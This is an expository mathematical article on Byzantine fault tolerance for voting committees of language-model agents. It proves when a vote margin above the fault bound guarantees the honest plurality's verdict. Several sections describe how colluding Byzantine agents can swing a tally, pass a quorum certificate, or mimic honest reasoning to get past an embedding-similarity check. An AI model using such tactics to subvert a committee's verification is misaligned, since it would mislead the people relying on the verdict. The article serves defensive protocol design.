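# When a committee of language-model agents must return the verdict of its honest members: vote margins and fault bounds

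## Votes, faults and the honest plurality

A language-model committee is a group of AI agents, each running on a large language model, that answer the same question and combine their answers by a vote. They can check scientific claims, make triage recommendations or judge the output of other models. As with a jury, the appeal is that the other members can outvote one that makes a mistake or is controlled by an attacker.

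Computer scientists have studied groups with dishonest members since about 1980, under the name of Byzantine fault tolerance. Much of that work concerns whether the honest members all reach the same answer. People who rely on a committee usually also want the published answer to be the one most of the honest members gave. Whether they can count on that depends on how many members may be dishonest and how far the winning answer leads.

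### Ten agents and one claim

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) tested a committee on fifty claims about the climate. That committee, which will serve as the example, has n = 10 agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. Each agent reads a claim and some evidence and returns a *verdict*, the label it votes for: "support", "refute" or "insufficient evidence".

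The *fault bound*, f, is the largest number of faulty agents that the protocol (the rules for exchanging and counting votes) is designed to tolerate. The designer sets it in advance; here f = 2. Some papers write t for the same quantity. The honest agents do not know the actual number of faulty agents, which may be lower than f. If it is higher, the protocol's guarantees no longer hold.

A faulty agent here is a *Byzantine agent*, which may do anything, including lie, collude, stay silent, or tell different agents different things. An *honest agent* follows the protocol and reports its own verdict, but it can still misread the evidence and vote for the wrong label.

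Because a Byzantine agent can stay silent, a protocol that waited for all ten votes might wait forever. Xu and Ounis's protocol therefore proceeds once n − f = 8 votes have arrived. The *delivered votes* are those that reached the count, and their number, N, is between eight and ten. A missing vote may also belong to an honest agent that was slow.

The protocol then finds the verdict with the most votes and its *margin* m, the lead over the runner-up among all delivered votes. It can *commit* (publish a final verdict) or *abort* (end the round without one).

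On one of the fifty claims the votes fell like this:

| | Support | Refute | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Byzantine agents | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered votes | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Only the bottom row is visible to the protocol, and it shows a tie, a margin of zero. The protocol broke exact ties in a fixed order that put "support" first, so it committed "support", the verdict of three honest agents, over "insufficient evidence", the verdict of five. No software had crashed, nobody had forged a vote, and the published result carried a valid cryptographic certificate. The scope of the classical guarantees explains how this could happen.

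### Why exact agreement needs 3f + 1 agents

If agents exchange votes directly, without signatures, they need the same list of votes before they can count them. A Byzantine agent can leave them with different lists by telling one colleague "support" and another "refute". Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that n ≥ 3f + 1 is necessary and sufficient for n processors to reach agreement when up to f are faulty. Three processors therefore cannot tolerate one faulty one, though it was generally assumed before this result that they could.

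In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story about generals and traitors, which gave the field its name. Their argument for three members carries over easily to agents. Suppose agent A sends its verdict to B and C, which then compare what they received.

Suppose that A is honest and sends "support" to both B and C, while C is Byzantine and tells B that A said "refute". B must accept "support", because that is what an honest agent sent. Now suppose that A is Byzantine and sends "support" to B and "refute" to C. C is honest and reports truthfully that A said "refute". B has received the same messages as before, so B must again accept "support". By the same reasoning, C must accept "refute", since as far as C can tell B might be the liar, and so two honest agents record different votes for A.

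The impossibility result for three agents with one traitor also applies to larger committees with f traitors and at most 3f members. Lamport and colleagues prove this by dividing the committee into three groups of at most f members and having each of three agents simulate one group. One traitor among the three agents then controls at most f simulated members. A protocol that worked for the committee would therefore also work for the three agents, which is impossible.

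Adding a fourth agent makes agreement possible when one agent is faulty. In the procedure of Pease and colleagues for n = 4 and f = 1, every agent announces its value and then passes on what it heard from the others. Each agent then has three reports of every other agent's value, one direct and two relayed, and takes the value that at least two of them share, or a default if no two match. If the agent being reported on is honest, its direct report and at least one relay are true, so the receiving agent takes the true value. If the agent being reported on is faulty, the other three are honest and relay faithfully, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same conclusion. For larger f, the procedure is recursive and takes f + 1 rounds of messages.

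Signatures make agreement easier because an agent can no longer misquote a signed message without exposing itself. Pease and colleagues showed that honest agents can then agree on a common list of votes however many of the others are faulty, provided messages arrive on time. But a common list is of limited use if most of the votes on it are lies. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) includes a proof that n must still exceed 2f for the output to respect even a unanimous honest vote. If half the committee votes "support", the other half votes "refute", and f is half of n, either half could be the Byzantine one, and the votes look identical in both cases.

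When messages can be late, signatures no longer lower the bound. The protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses signed messages and still needs 3f + 1 machines. It must be able to proceed after n − f replies, since f machines may never answer. But the f machines that did not answer may be honest and slow, in which case f of those that did answer are faulty. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, and hence n > 3f. Tolerating two faulty agents therefore requires at least seven agents, and the committee of ten is large enough to tolerate three.

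The bound describes what a suitable deterministic algorithm can achieve, not what language models do when prompted to agree. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted agents can fail to converge even when n is well above 3f + 1, and Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, saw frequent failures even with no Byzantine agent present. In the committee of ten, the language models supply the verdicts, and ordinary software exchanges and counts them.

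### What a certificate proves

A *quorum certificate* is a set of signatures from at least 2f + 1 different agents on one result. At most f of the signers can be Byzantine. That leaves at least

(2f + 1) − f = f + 1

honest signers. With f = 2, a certificate has five signatures, and at least three are honest. The argument needs signatures that nobody can forge and a verifier that counts each agent once. A Byzantine agent may sign two conflicting results with its own key, but it adds only one signature to each certificate.

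In a committee of exactly 3f + 1 agents, any two certificates of 2f + 1 signatures share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 signers, so at least one honest agent signed both. If honest agents sign only one result per round, two certificates from the same round cannot conflict. This overlap is not guaranteed in a larger committee. For example, with ten agents and five signatures per certificate, two certificates can have no signer in common. Xu and Ounis therefore rule out conflicting certificates in another way. Their broadcast layer gives every honest agent the same list of votes, and each honest agent applies the same deterministic rule to that list and signs only the result. Since every certificate contains an honest signature, all certificates in a round carry the same result.

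In their protocol, the signers come from the group that voted for the winner, so a certificate for "support" proves that at least three honest agents voted "support". In the round above, exactly three did. The certificate was sound, but it gave no information about the five honest agents who voted differently.

### Agreement and validity

*Agreement* means that no two honest agents accept different outputs, and *termination* means that every honest agent eventually decides. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Validity of Consensus* that an algorithm with a fixed output satisfies both requirements. An example is a committee whose agents are all programmed to output "refute" whatever the evidence. A third requirement, *validity*, is needed to rule out such algorithms, and it ties the output to the honest agents' inputs. The paper defines validity as a function that maps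 each possible set of honest inputs to its admissible outputs.

Many functions could define validity, but some are worthless. Civit and colleagues call a validity requirement trivial if one fixed output is admissible in every case, since an algorithm can meet it by always returning that output. They proved that when n ≤ 3f, in a network where message delays become bounded only after an unknown time, deterministic algorithms can meet only trivial requirements. A meaningful validity rule in this setting therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1, but this bound doesn't determine which rule to use.

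The usual choice binds only under unanimity:

- if every honest agent starts with the same verdict v, the only admissible output is v;
- otherwise, every verdict is admissible.

Civit and colleagues call this strong validity. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) also uses the more descriptive name strong unanimity.

The eight honest agents who split 5–3 are not unanimous, so the second line of the rule applies and all three verdicts are admissible. The committee may return "support", which most honest agents rejected, or "refute", which none of them chose. A 7–1 split would have the same effect, because a single dissenter is enough to remove the constraint. The honest agents were unanimous on 40% of Xu and Ounis's fifty tasks, so the unanimity rule would have permitted any output on the other 60%.

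The rule is stronger when only two answers are possible. If honest agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, each answer has at least one honest backer, so the output always matches some honest agent's view. This guarantee no longer holds with more than two answers. Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of parties trying to agree on the temperature of a room. Measurement error makes the honest readings differ slightly, so the honest parties are not unanimous, and the rule allows a temperature that a corrupted party made up. The strong consensus problem uses a stricter rule, which allows only outputs that some honest agent proposed, and has its own impossibility results. Even this stricter rule would have accepted "support" in the 5–3 round.

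Lamport and colleagues, who founded the field, required that the loyal generals agree and that a small number of traitors be unable to make them adopt a bad plan. They did not define a bad plan, but they proposed a majority vote and observed that a few traitors could sway it only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided between attack and retreat, in which case neither decision could be called bad.

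This is reasonable for generals with two defensible plans, but much less so for a committee that judges facts. When honest agents divide 5–3 between "insufficient evidence" and "support", the two answers can have quite different consequences for whoever reads the result, and one may be plainly wrong. A protocol would also need a numerical definition of "almost evenly divided".

### What the tally hides

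*Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule, voting validity, that would have caught the bad commit. It requires the output to be the *honest plurality*, the verdict that more honest agents chose than any other.

A plurality can fall short of a majority. Suppose the eight honest agents split 4–2–2 among "support", "refute" and "insufficient evidence". "Support" is the honest plurality but not an *honest majority*, which requires more than half of the honest votes. With only two verdicts and no tie, the plurality is always a majority, so the distinction matters only with three or more verdicts. A 4–4 split has no honest plurality in the sense used here, although Xu and Ounis break such ties by the protocol's fixed order when scoring their protocol.

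Voting validity refers to the count of honest votes, which nobody in the committee can make. Suppose ten agents, two of them Byzantine, cast six votes for "support" and four for "insufficient evidence". Anyone can check that the margin is 2, but the tally doesn't determine the *honest gap*, which is the lead of the most popular verdict over the next among honest agents only. If both Byzantine agents voted "insufficient evidence", the honest agents split 6–2 and the gap is 4. If the Byzantine agents took one side each, the honest split is 5–3 and the gap is 2. If both voted "support", the honest agents are tied at 4–4 and the gap is 0.

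A larger lead in the tally is not always safer. Xu and colleagues describe ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, so that n = 3f + 1. The seven honest nodes choose among four options and vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, which makes option 0 the honest plurality by one vote. All three Byzantine nodes then vote for option 1, which wins the tally by five votes to three. There are enough nodes for exact agreement, but the honest nodes could all agree on the wrong result.

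In that example the false lead of 2 is smaller than f = 3. This is no accident, since a margin above f excludes any such reversal. Three questions then have to be answered, and they call for different kinds of evidence:

1. When must the committed verdict match the honest plurality, and could a cleverer protocol manage with a smaller lead? This is a matter for proof.
2. How often do committees of language models meet the condition? That depends on how widely honest agents disagree, and also on whether f really bounds the number of bad votes. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and recommend different software and different administrators to make it so. Ten copies of one model are a long way from that.
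3. Is the honest plurality correct? Only a comparison with known answers can settle this, because honest agents who share a mistake can produce a wide margin for a false verdict.

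## Proofs about a finished count: how large the lead must be

Suppose voting has ended and every honest agent holds the same list of delivered votes, with at most one vote per agent. At most f of these votes are Byzantine, but nobody knows which. The committee can safely commit the verdict with the most votes if it leads the runner-up by more than f votes. With f = 2, the committee of ten needs a lead of at least three.

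Xu and Ounis prove this rule and show that a lead of f or less is not enough. They also prove a second rule, which depends on the winner's number of votes rather than on its lead. Together, the two rules settle whether a committee could commit more often, with the same certainty, by comparing its agents' reasoning as well as their votes.

### The margin theorem

Let w be the winning verdict and v any other verdict. T(w) is the number of delivered votes for w, of which h(w) come from honest agents and b(w) from Byzantine ones, so T(w) = h(w) + b(w). The same notation applies to v. The protocol has access to T but not to h or b.

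The theorem states that if m > f, then w is the honest plurality, and the honest gap is at least m − f. The proof takes five steps.

1. The margin m is the lead of w over the runner-up, and no other verdict has more votes than the runner-up. So T(w) − T(v) ≥ m.
2. Writing each total as honest plus Byzantine votes gives h(w) + b(w) − h(v) − b(v) ≥ m.
3. Moving the Byzantine votes to the right gives h(w) − h(v) ≥ m − b(w) + b(v).
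4. There are at most f Byzantine votes in all, so b(w) ≤ f, and b(v) cannot be negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least m − f.
5. Votes are whole numbers, so m > f means m ≥ f + 1. Hence h(w) − h(v) ≥ 1.

Since v could be any verdict other than w, more honest agents voted for w than for any other verdict, so the honest vote is not tied for first place.

For example, ten delivered votes might split 6–3–1 with f = 2, giving a margin m of 3. If both Byzantine agents voted for the winner, the honest votes split 4–3–1 and the winner is still ahead by one. If both voted for the runner-up, the honest votes split 6–1–1 and the winner's true lead is five. By Step 3, the winner's honest lead over the runner-up lies between m − f and m + f, but the protocol cannot determine where in that range.

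The proof uses f, the declared bound, rather than the number of Byzantine agents that actually voted. If only one voted, the honest gap is at least m − 1, but the protocol cannot detect this, so it cannot safely replace f with 1.

The required lead depends on how many Byzantine agents the committee tolerates, not on the committee's size. A committee of 100 that tolerates two Byzantine agents can commit on a 40–37–23 split, because even if both voted for the leading verdict, the honest votes still favor it 38–37–23. If the same committee tolerates 33 Byzantine agents, the most that the 3f + 1 bound allows, it needs a lead of 34 votes. With two verdicts and all votes delivered, that means at least 67 votes to 33.

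### How the Byzantine agents should vote

The worst case in step 4 has all f Byzantine votes on the winner and none on the runner-up. It is easier to see why from the attacker's side. Suppose that u is the honest plurality, that it leads w by d honest votes, and that the attacker wants the committee to commit w. A Byzantine vote for w raises its count by one. A vote for a third verdict does nothing to close the distance between w and u, and a vote for u widens it. The attacker should therefore put every vote on w, which then finishes ahead of u by

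f − d

votes. Since d is at least 1, a verdict that is behind among the honest agents can never win by more than f − 1.

In the ten-node example that Xu and colleagues used to illustrate voting validity, f = 3 and d = 1, and the false lead of 2 reaches this limit.

In the climate committee's bad round, d and f were both 2, so the two Byzantine agents could at most force the 5–5 tie. They could have beaten a slightly more divided committee. If one of the five honest agents behind "insufficient evidence" had voted "refute" instead, the honest split would have been 4–3–1, and the two Byzantine votes would have given "support" an outright 5–4–1 win.

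Xu and Ounis distinguish attackers by what they know. A *rushing* attacker reads the honest votes of the round before it submits its own, and a *static* attacker does not. The theorem covers both because it holds for any Byzantine votes. Seeing the honest votes first helps an attacker find the weak spot, but it isn't essential, since the attackers in the 5–5 round were static.

Byzantine agents can also prevent a commit by voting for the runner-up. This reduces the margin by up to f, so a margin above f is guaranteed only if the honest votes alone give a lead of more than 2f.

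### Why a lead of f or less is not enough

To show that the threshold cannot be lowered, Xu and Ounis construct a count for each margin m ≤ f in which the theorem's conclusion fails. In each count, the winner has enough votes to obtain a quorum certificate, which needs 2f + 1 signatures, so the conclusion fails even with a certificate.

- The winner w has 2f + 1 votes, and all f Byzantine agents are among them. That leaves it f + 1 honest votes.
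- A rival u has 2f + 1 − m votes, all honest.
- Any remaining agents are honest and vote for other verdicts, each of which gets fewer votes than u.

The margin is m, as required. Since m ≤ f, the rival has at least f + 1 honest votes. If m < f, the rival has more honest votes than the winner, and if m = f, they have the same number.

With n = 10 and f = 2, the construction gives these counts:

| Margin | Delivered votes (w–u–other) | Honest votes (w–u–other) | Among honest agents |
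|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–4–1 | 3–4–1 | w loses |
| 2 | 5–3–2 | 3–3–2 | w and u tie |

At a margin of zero, the same recipe gives a delivered vote of 5–5 and an honest vote of 3–5, the same counts as in the climate committee's bad round.

The two leading groups need (2f + 1) + (2f + 1 − m) votes between them, so the construction requires

n ≥ 4f + 2 − m.

For f = 2, that means nine agents at a margin of 1 and eight at a margin of 2. Ten agents are enough for both margins.

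When m = f, whether the commit is valid depends on how an honest tie is treated. By step 4, the winner cannot be behind among honest votes, but it may be level, which leaves no strict honest plurality. Xu and Ounis's scoring then uses a tie-break order that puts "support" first and "insufficient evidence" last. If "support" leads the 5–3–2 count and "insufficient evidence" is second, the honest 3–3 tie also goes to "support", and the commit counts as valid. If the two labels are swapped, the protocol commits "insufficient evidence" while the honest tie still goes to "support", so the commit counts as invalid. An attacker who can choose which label to promote will choose the second arrangement. Requiring m > f avoids the problem.

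A protocol that must never be wrong has to abort on every count in which the margin m is at most f and the winner w has at least f votes, as every winner with a quorum does. Aborting on only one bad count for each margin is not enough. In any count of this kind, f of the winner's votes could be Byzantine and all other votes honest. The winner would then have T(w) − f honest votes and the runner-up T(w) − m, which is at least as many, so the winner may not be the honest plurality. Committing the runner-up or any lower verdict would be no safer, because it is also possible that no Byzantine agent voted and that verdict simply lost.

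Examining the messages more closely does not make a smaller margin safe either, because a Byzantine agent can follow the protocol exactly and write what an honest agent would have written. The record of the round can then be identical whichever f of the winner's voters are Byzantine. To commit safely at a smaller margin, a protocol would need information from another source, such as proof that a particular agent is faulty.

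The count alone cannot rule out that a verdict with a small margin is wrong, though this does not make such a verdict likely to be wrong. Xu and Ounis recommend a minimum margin of 1 as the default for their protocol, because requiring a margin above f makes it abort more often. A minimum of 1 excludes exact ties, so it would have stopped the 5–5 commit, but it would not stop 5–4–1. Xu and Ounis state that it gives no deterministic guarantee, meaning one that holds in every round with at most f Byzantine agents.

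In the first version of their paper, Xu and Ounis placed all f Byzantine votes in the winning group, compared the remaining honest votes, and concluded that m > f was required. They later said that this established only that the condition was necessary. The appendix referred readers to the main text for a full proof, but the main text did not contain one. The revised version lists the omission among its errata and proves that m > f is also sufficient. The gap was small, since the first version had already identified the most damaging arrangement of Byzantine votes but had not proved that no other arrangement does more damage. Steps 3 and 4 prove this by covering every arrangement at once.

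### When the size of the winning group is enough

The second rule concerns the number of votes for the winner, which for brevity is g. If

g > (n + f)/2,

then more than half of the honest agents whose votes arrived voted for w, and the margin is greater than f. The rule thus delivers an honest majority, where the margin theorem guarantees only a plurality.

To prove the first part, count the honest votes on each side. At most f of the g votes for w are Byzantine, so the number of honest votes for w is at least

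g − f > (n + f)/2 − f = (n − f)/2.

At most n − g delivered votes went to other verdicts. Even if all of them were honest, their number is

n − g < n − (n + f)/2 = (n − f)/2.

So w has more honest votes than all the other verdicts combined. The margin follows from the same numbers. The runner-up has at most n − g votes, which gives

m ≥ g − (n − g) = 2g − n > f.

For n = 10 and f = 2, the winner needs more than (n + f)/2 = 6 votes, so at least seven. At least five of those seven are honest, and any other verdict has at most three honest votes. Six votes would not be enough, because only four of them might be honest and the other four votes might all be honest too.

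The rule is another form of the margin theorem. We can treat every verdict except w as a single verdict, "not w". If w leads "not w" by more than f, then by the margin theorem more honest agents chose w than chose "not w", so a majority of the honest agents chose w.

Protocol designers also use this threshold to prevent a committee from certifying two conflicting decisions. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies this problem for committees of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. Any two groups of q agents from a committee of n share at least 2q − n members. That overlap is certain to exceed f, and so to include an honest agent, exactly when q > (n + f)/2. The threshold is the same because 2q − n is also the lead that a group of q has over the rest of the committee.

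A large group always has a large margin, but a smaller group can have one too. Suppose that one of the ten votes fails to arrive and the other nine split 5–2–2. The margin is 3, which exceeds f = 2, so the winner is certain to be the honest plurality. If both Byzantine agents backed it, however, the honest votes are 3–2–2, and the winner has less than half of them.

This example also refutes a remark in the revised paper. While proving a later result, Xu and Ounis say that a margin above f implies a winning group of at least (N + f + 1)/2. With N = 9 and f = 2, that would be six votes, but the winner here has five. The error does not affect their proof, which, as they correctly note, does not need the remark.

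The remark does hold when all n votes arrive and there are only two verdicts. The loser then has n − g votes, so the margin m is 2g − n, and the conditions m > f and g > (n + f)/2 are equivalent. The margin is larger than 2g − n if a third verdict splits the opposition, as in 5–2–2, or if a vote is missing. For example, if only eight of ten votes arrive and they split 6–2, the margin is 4, although the winner has fewer than the seven votes that the size rule requires.

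Ten votes can divide among three verdicts in fourteen ways, if one ignores which verdict receives which count. In twelve of these the winner has the five votes needed for a certificate with f = 2. Eight have a margin above 2, and in six of those eight the winner has at least seven votes. The counts near the boundaries are these:

| Delivered votes | Margin | Honest votes if both Byzantine agents backed the winner | Guaranteed for the winner |
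|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3–0 | 4 | 5–3–0 | honest majority |
| 7–2–1 | 5 | 5–2–1 | honest majority |
| 6–2–2 | 4 | 4–2–2 | honest plurality |
| 6–3–1 | 3 | 4–3–1 | honest plurality |
| 6–4–0 | 2 | 4–4–0 | neither |
| 5–3–2 | 2 | 3–3–2 | neither |
| 5–4–1 | 1 | 3–4–1 | neither |
| 5–5–0 | 0 | 3–5–0 | neither |

A winner with six votes is safe in two of these rows and unsafe in a third, depending on how the other four votes divide. A protocol that checks only the size of the winning group has to reject all three. One that checks the margin can accept 6–2–2 and 6–3–1, but it guarantees only a plurality instead of a majority.

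### Why a quorum of 2f + 1 is enough only at n = 3f + 1

Designers often use 2f + 1 matching votes as the condition for committing, and in the smallest committee that can tolerate f faults this works. By the size rule, a winner with 2f + 1 votes is safe if

2f + 1 > (n + f)/2.

Doubling both sides gives 4f + 2 > n + f, or n < 3f + 2. Since the committee must have at least 3f + 1 members, n must equal 3f + 1.

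The margin leads to the same answer. A winner with at least 2f + 1 votes leaves at most n − 2f − 1 for everyone else, so its lead is at least

(2f + 1) − (n − 2f − 1) = 4f + 2 − n.

At n = 3f + 1 this is f + 1, just above the threshold, and the quorum therefore enforces the margin without any separate check. It also means that nobody can build the counterexamples above in a committee of this size, because with m ≤ f they need at least 3f + 2 agents. Every additional agent reduces the guaranteed lead by one. For f = 2, a winner with five votes might face these situations:

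| Committee size | Closest possible count | Honest votes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5–2 | 3–2 |
| 8 | 5–3 | 3–3 |
| 9 | 5–4 | 3–4 |
| 10 | 5–5 | 3–5 |

A five-vote quorum guarantees that the winner leads among honest agents only when the committee has seven members, which is 3f + 1 for f = 2. In committees larger than ten, a winner with five or more votes can still be tied with its rival or barely ahead, so the quorum does not guarantee that lead.

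*Odontoceti* (2025), a blockchain protocol design, gives a short counting argument for why the boundary falls here. Two quorums backing conflicting decisions would each need f + 1 honest nodes. Together with the f faulty nodes, that makes 3f + 2, one more than a network of 3f + 1 has. In a committee of 3f + 2 agents, the honest members can tie, with f + 1 choosing each of two verdicts. If all f Byzantine agents join one side, that side wins by 2f + 1 votes to f + 1.

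Lowering f can therefore weaken a committee's protection. A committee of ten can be set up for f = 3, because 3f + 1 = 10. It then requires seven matching votes, and a winner with seven leads by at least four, which is more than f. If the designer decides that three Byzantine agents is too pessimistic and sets f = 2, the quorum falls to five and no longer protects the honest plurality, even against two Byzantine agents.

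Lowering f by one reduces the quorum, 2f + 1, by two votes, but reduces the size rule's threshold, (n + f)/2, by only half a vote. For ten agents, the size rule and the quorum both require seven votes when f is 3. When f is 2, the size rule still requires seven but the quorum is five, and when f is 1, they are six and three.

A designer can avoid this by setting the quorum according to committee size. Saltini and Hyland-Wood (2019), in *Correctness Analysis of Istanbul Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, examine a blockchain protocol in which f is always the largest number that n allows. They show that any two quorums of two-thirds of the nodes, rounded up, have an honest node in common. For ten agents, this quorum is seven. A two-thirds quorum also satisfies the size rule in every committee, because f is at most (n − 1)/3, which makes (n + f)/2 smaller than two-thirds of n. A designer can instead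 keep the quorum of 2f + 1 for the certificate and test the margin separately, which accepts more counts, including 6–3–1 and 6–2–2 with f = 2.

### Whether comparing the agents' reasoning allows more commits

In Xu and Ounis's protocol, each agent submits its verdict with a confidence score, a list of evidence, a rationale and a restatement of the claim. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, represents each submission as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Submissions that the encoder treats as similar point in nearly the same direction.

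Within the group that voted for the winner, the protocol looks for a *core* of at least 2f + 1 submissions that lie within a fixed angle, about 37 degrees, of one central submission. If it finds a core, it commits the verdict along with a numerical summary of the core's reasoning. If it doesn't, it can commit the verdict alone. Similar reasoning might be extra evidence of agreement, in which case a committee could use it to commit safely in rounds where the vote is too close.

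Their containment lemma rules this out for cores large enough to carry a guarantee. If the core has more than (n + f)/2 members, the margin is greater than f. Everyone in the core voted for the winner, so the winner has more than (n + f)/2 votes. That leaves fewer than (n − f)/2 votes for any other verdict, and the difference is greater than f.

A corollary compares two complete protocols. The first has two ways to commit, both strict enough to guarantee the honest plurality:

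- the core has more than (n + f)/2 members;
- the winner has at least 2f + 1 votes and a margin above f.

The second protocol can commit only under the second condition, which amounts to a majority vote with a certificate and a margin check. This condition holds whenever the first does. The lemma guarantees the margin, and n ≥ 3f + 1 guarantees enough votes, because a group larger than (n + f)/2 then has more than 2f + ½ members, and so at least 2f + 1. Both protocols therefore commit in the same rounds, and since they count the same votes, they commit the same verdicts.

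The two rules agreed on all fifty climate claims. Xu and Ounis treat this as a check on their software, not as evidence for the corollary, which would hold whatever the data showed. A protocol that used only the core condition would commit less often than the plain vote. It would abort on a 6–3–1 vote, where the core cannot have seven members, and on a 7–3 vote in which the seven agents gave very different reasons.

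The comparison is fair only if both protocols give the same guarantee. A weaker core condition can produce more commits, but the extra commits may lack that guarantee. The original protocol accepted any core of 2f + 1 members, regardless of the margin. In the fifty rounds against static attackers, it committed in exactly one round where a certified majority vote with a minimum margin of 1 did not. The vote in that round was 5–5, and all five submissions for "support", including the two from Byzantine agents, were similar enough to form a core.

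In the first version of the paper, Xu and Ounis wrote that the protocol required a margin of at least 1, but only the fallback did. They also recorded the bad commit as having come through the fallback, when it had passed the test of reasoning. The revision corrects both statements and applies the minimum margin to both routes.

A better encoder would not change the corollary, which makes no assumption about how well the encoder works. A Byzantine agent could still imitate an honest one, and a rushing attacker could copy an honest rationale. A test of reasoning could lower the required margin only if it proved that particular agents were faulty. The protocol could then discard their votes and reduce f by the number discarded. Suppose the votes split 5–3–2 with f = 2, and one of the two agents in third place is provably Byzantine. Without its vote the count is 5–3–1 and at most one Byzantine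 vote remains, so the leader's margin of 2 is enough.

The gain from exposing an agent depends on how it voted. If it voted for the winner, discarding its vote lowers both the margin and the fault bound by one, so the committee is no closer to committing. This is expected, since the theorem already assumes that the Byzantine votes are on the winner. Exposing an agent that voted for something else does help.

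Proof of this kind is hard to obtain from language models, because honest ones also make strange mistakes. Xu and Ounis found that 3 of 100 submissions from rushing Byzantine agents cited evidence that did not exist in the task. In a separate run with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 13 of 800 honest submissions failed the required format at the first attempt. A protocol may reject a defective submission, but the defect does not prove that one fewer attacker remains.

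The margin also matters to people who read the result later. When the protocol commits a verdict alone, the signatures cover the winner's vote count, the margin m, n and f. A reader who has those figures can check them against the signatures and accept the verdict only if m > f, even though the protocol used a lower threshold. When the protocol commits a verdict with a summary of the reasoning, the signatures cover the summary, the protocol's settings, the round and the verdict, but not the margin. This record is supposed to be stronger, but its reader also needs the votes to know whether the verdict was certain to match the honest plurality.

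## Impossibility theorems about divided honest votes

The margin theorem applies to votes already cast, but a committee's designer needs to know beforehand how divided the honest agents can be while the protocol is still guaranteed to return their plurality verdict. This depends on the honest gap, which is the plurality verdict's lead over the runner-up among honest votes. If the gap is above f, a plain vote count returns the right verdict whatever the Byzantine agents do. If it is f or less, they can produce a record that fits two opposite honest results. A protocol that may abort but must never return a wrong verdict is guaranteed to commit only if the gap is above 2f.

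Except where stated otherwise, the results below assume that messages arrive on time.

### Requirements short of a plurality

The earliest of these results concerns a much weaker requirement than returning a plurality. *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) studied what later papers call strong consensus, in which the output only has to be a value that some honest agent proposed. Neiger showed that with k possible values, the problem is unsolvable when n ≤ kf, so the number of honest agents required grows with k.

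Suppose ten agents, two of them Byzantine, choose among five answers, and each answer gets two votes. The two Byzantine agents could be the pair that voted for any one of these answers, so whichever answer the protocol returns may be one that no honest agent gave.

With three verdicts and f = 2, the bound requires seven agents, which the committee needs anyway for exact agreement. The bound matters more for open questions. If ten agents choose among ten or more possible answers, one Byzantine agent makes strong consensus impossible.

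The bound describes the worst split of honest votes, and most splits are easier to handle. Xu and colleagues point out that strong consensus is achievable whenever more than f honest agents share a verdict. A verdict backed only by Byzantine agents has at most f votes, so it cannot win the count. Eight honest agents choosing among three verdicts always meet this condition when f = 2, because at least three of them must agree.

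*Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2003) comes closer to guaranteeing the honest plurality. Its δ-differential consensus allows the chosen value to have at most δ fewer honest votes than any other value. With δ = 0, the output would have to win or tie for the honest plurality. Xu and colleagues summarize the result as an impossibility whenever n ≤ 3f or δ < f, so the best general guarantee is a shortfall of at most f votes.

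A plain count achieves this. The winner has at least as many votes as any rival, and at most f of its votes are Byzantine, so no rival can lead it by more than f honest votes. In the climate committee's 5–5 round, "support" won with three honest votes against five. That shortfall is exactly f = 2, so the result satisfied differential consensus.

*Conditions on Input Vectors for Consensus Solvability in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Mostéfaoui, Rajsbaum and Raynal, 2003) restricts the inputs instead of relaxing the requirement. It studies networks with no limit on message delays, where the possibility of a single crash makes deterministic consensus impossible in general. It shows that consensus becomes possible if the inputs are known in advance to satisfy certain conditions, one of which is that the most common value among all n inputs leads the second most common by more than f. An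 agent may be missing up to f inputs, but even if all of them were the most common value, that value would still lead among the inputs the agent has, so every agent picks the same value.

With two values, this condition is equivalent to the size rule. But agents in this model crash rather than lie, and they only have to agree on some agent's input, so a guarantee about the honest plurality needs a separate argument.

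### Elections with Byzantine voters

Chauhan and Garg (2013), in *Democratic Elections in Faulty Distributed Systems*, treated the problem as an election in which voters rank the candidates. The voters first agree on everyone's ballot and then apply a fixed rule to choose a winner. Chauhan and Garg found that even with two candidates, no protocol can guarantee electing the honest majority's choice if f ≥ n/4. With eight voters and f = 2, the two faulty voters can turn an honest 4–2 split into a 4–4 tie, and no protocol can distinguish the honest votes from the faulty ones.

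Keeping f below n/4 does not guarantee that the committee returns the honest majority's verdict. With ten agents and f = 2, for example, the two faulty agents can turn an honest 5–3 split into a 5–5 tie by voting with the minority. Chauhan and Garg list no case in which the requirement is solvable.

They did find a solvable alternative for three or more candidates. A candidate whom every honest voter ranks first must win, and a candidate whom most honest voters rank last must not. Their protocol first removes every candidate who is last on more than (n − f)/2 ballots. Because there are only n last places and f < n/3, it can remove at most two candidates. It then chooses among the rest by first preferences.

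Their own example ballot shows what this gives up. Seven voters, two of them Byzantine, rank candidates a, b and c:

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest | b | a | c |
| Two honest | c | a | b |
| One Byzantine | c | a | b |
| One Byzantine | a | b | c |

A candidate with three or more last places is removed. Candidate c has four and b has three, so a wins, although no honest voter ranked it first. Most honest voters ranked b first, and b would have survived without one Byzantine ballot. Choosing a is defensible as a compromise between preferences, since every honest voter ranked it second. Such a compromise is less attractive for factual verdicts, where "insufficient evidence" could win by being everyone's second choice.

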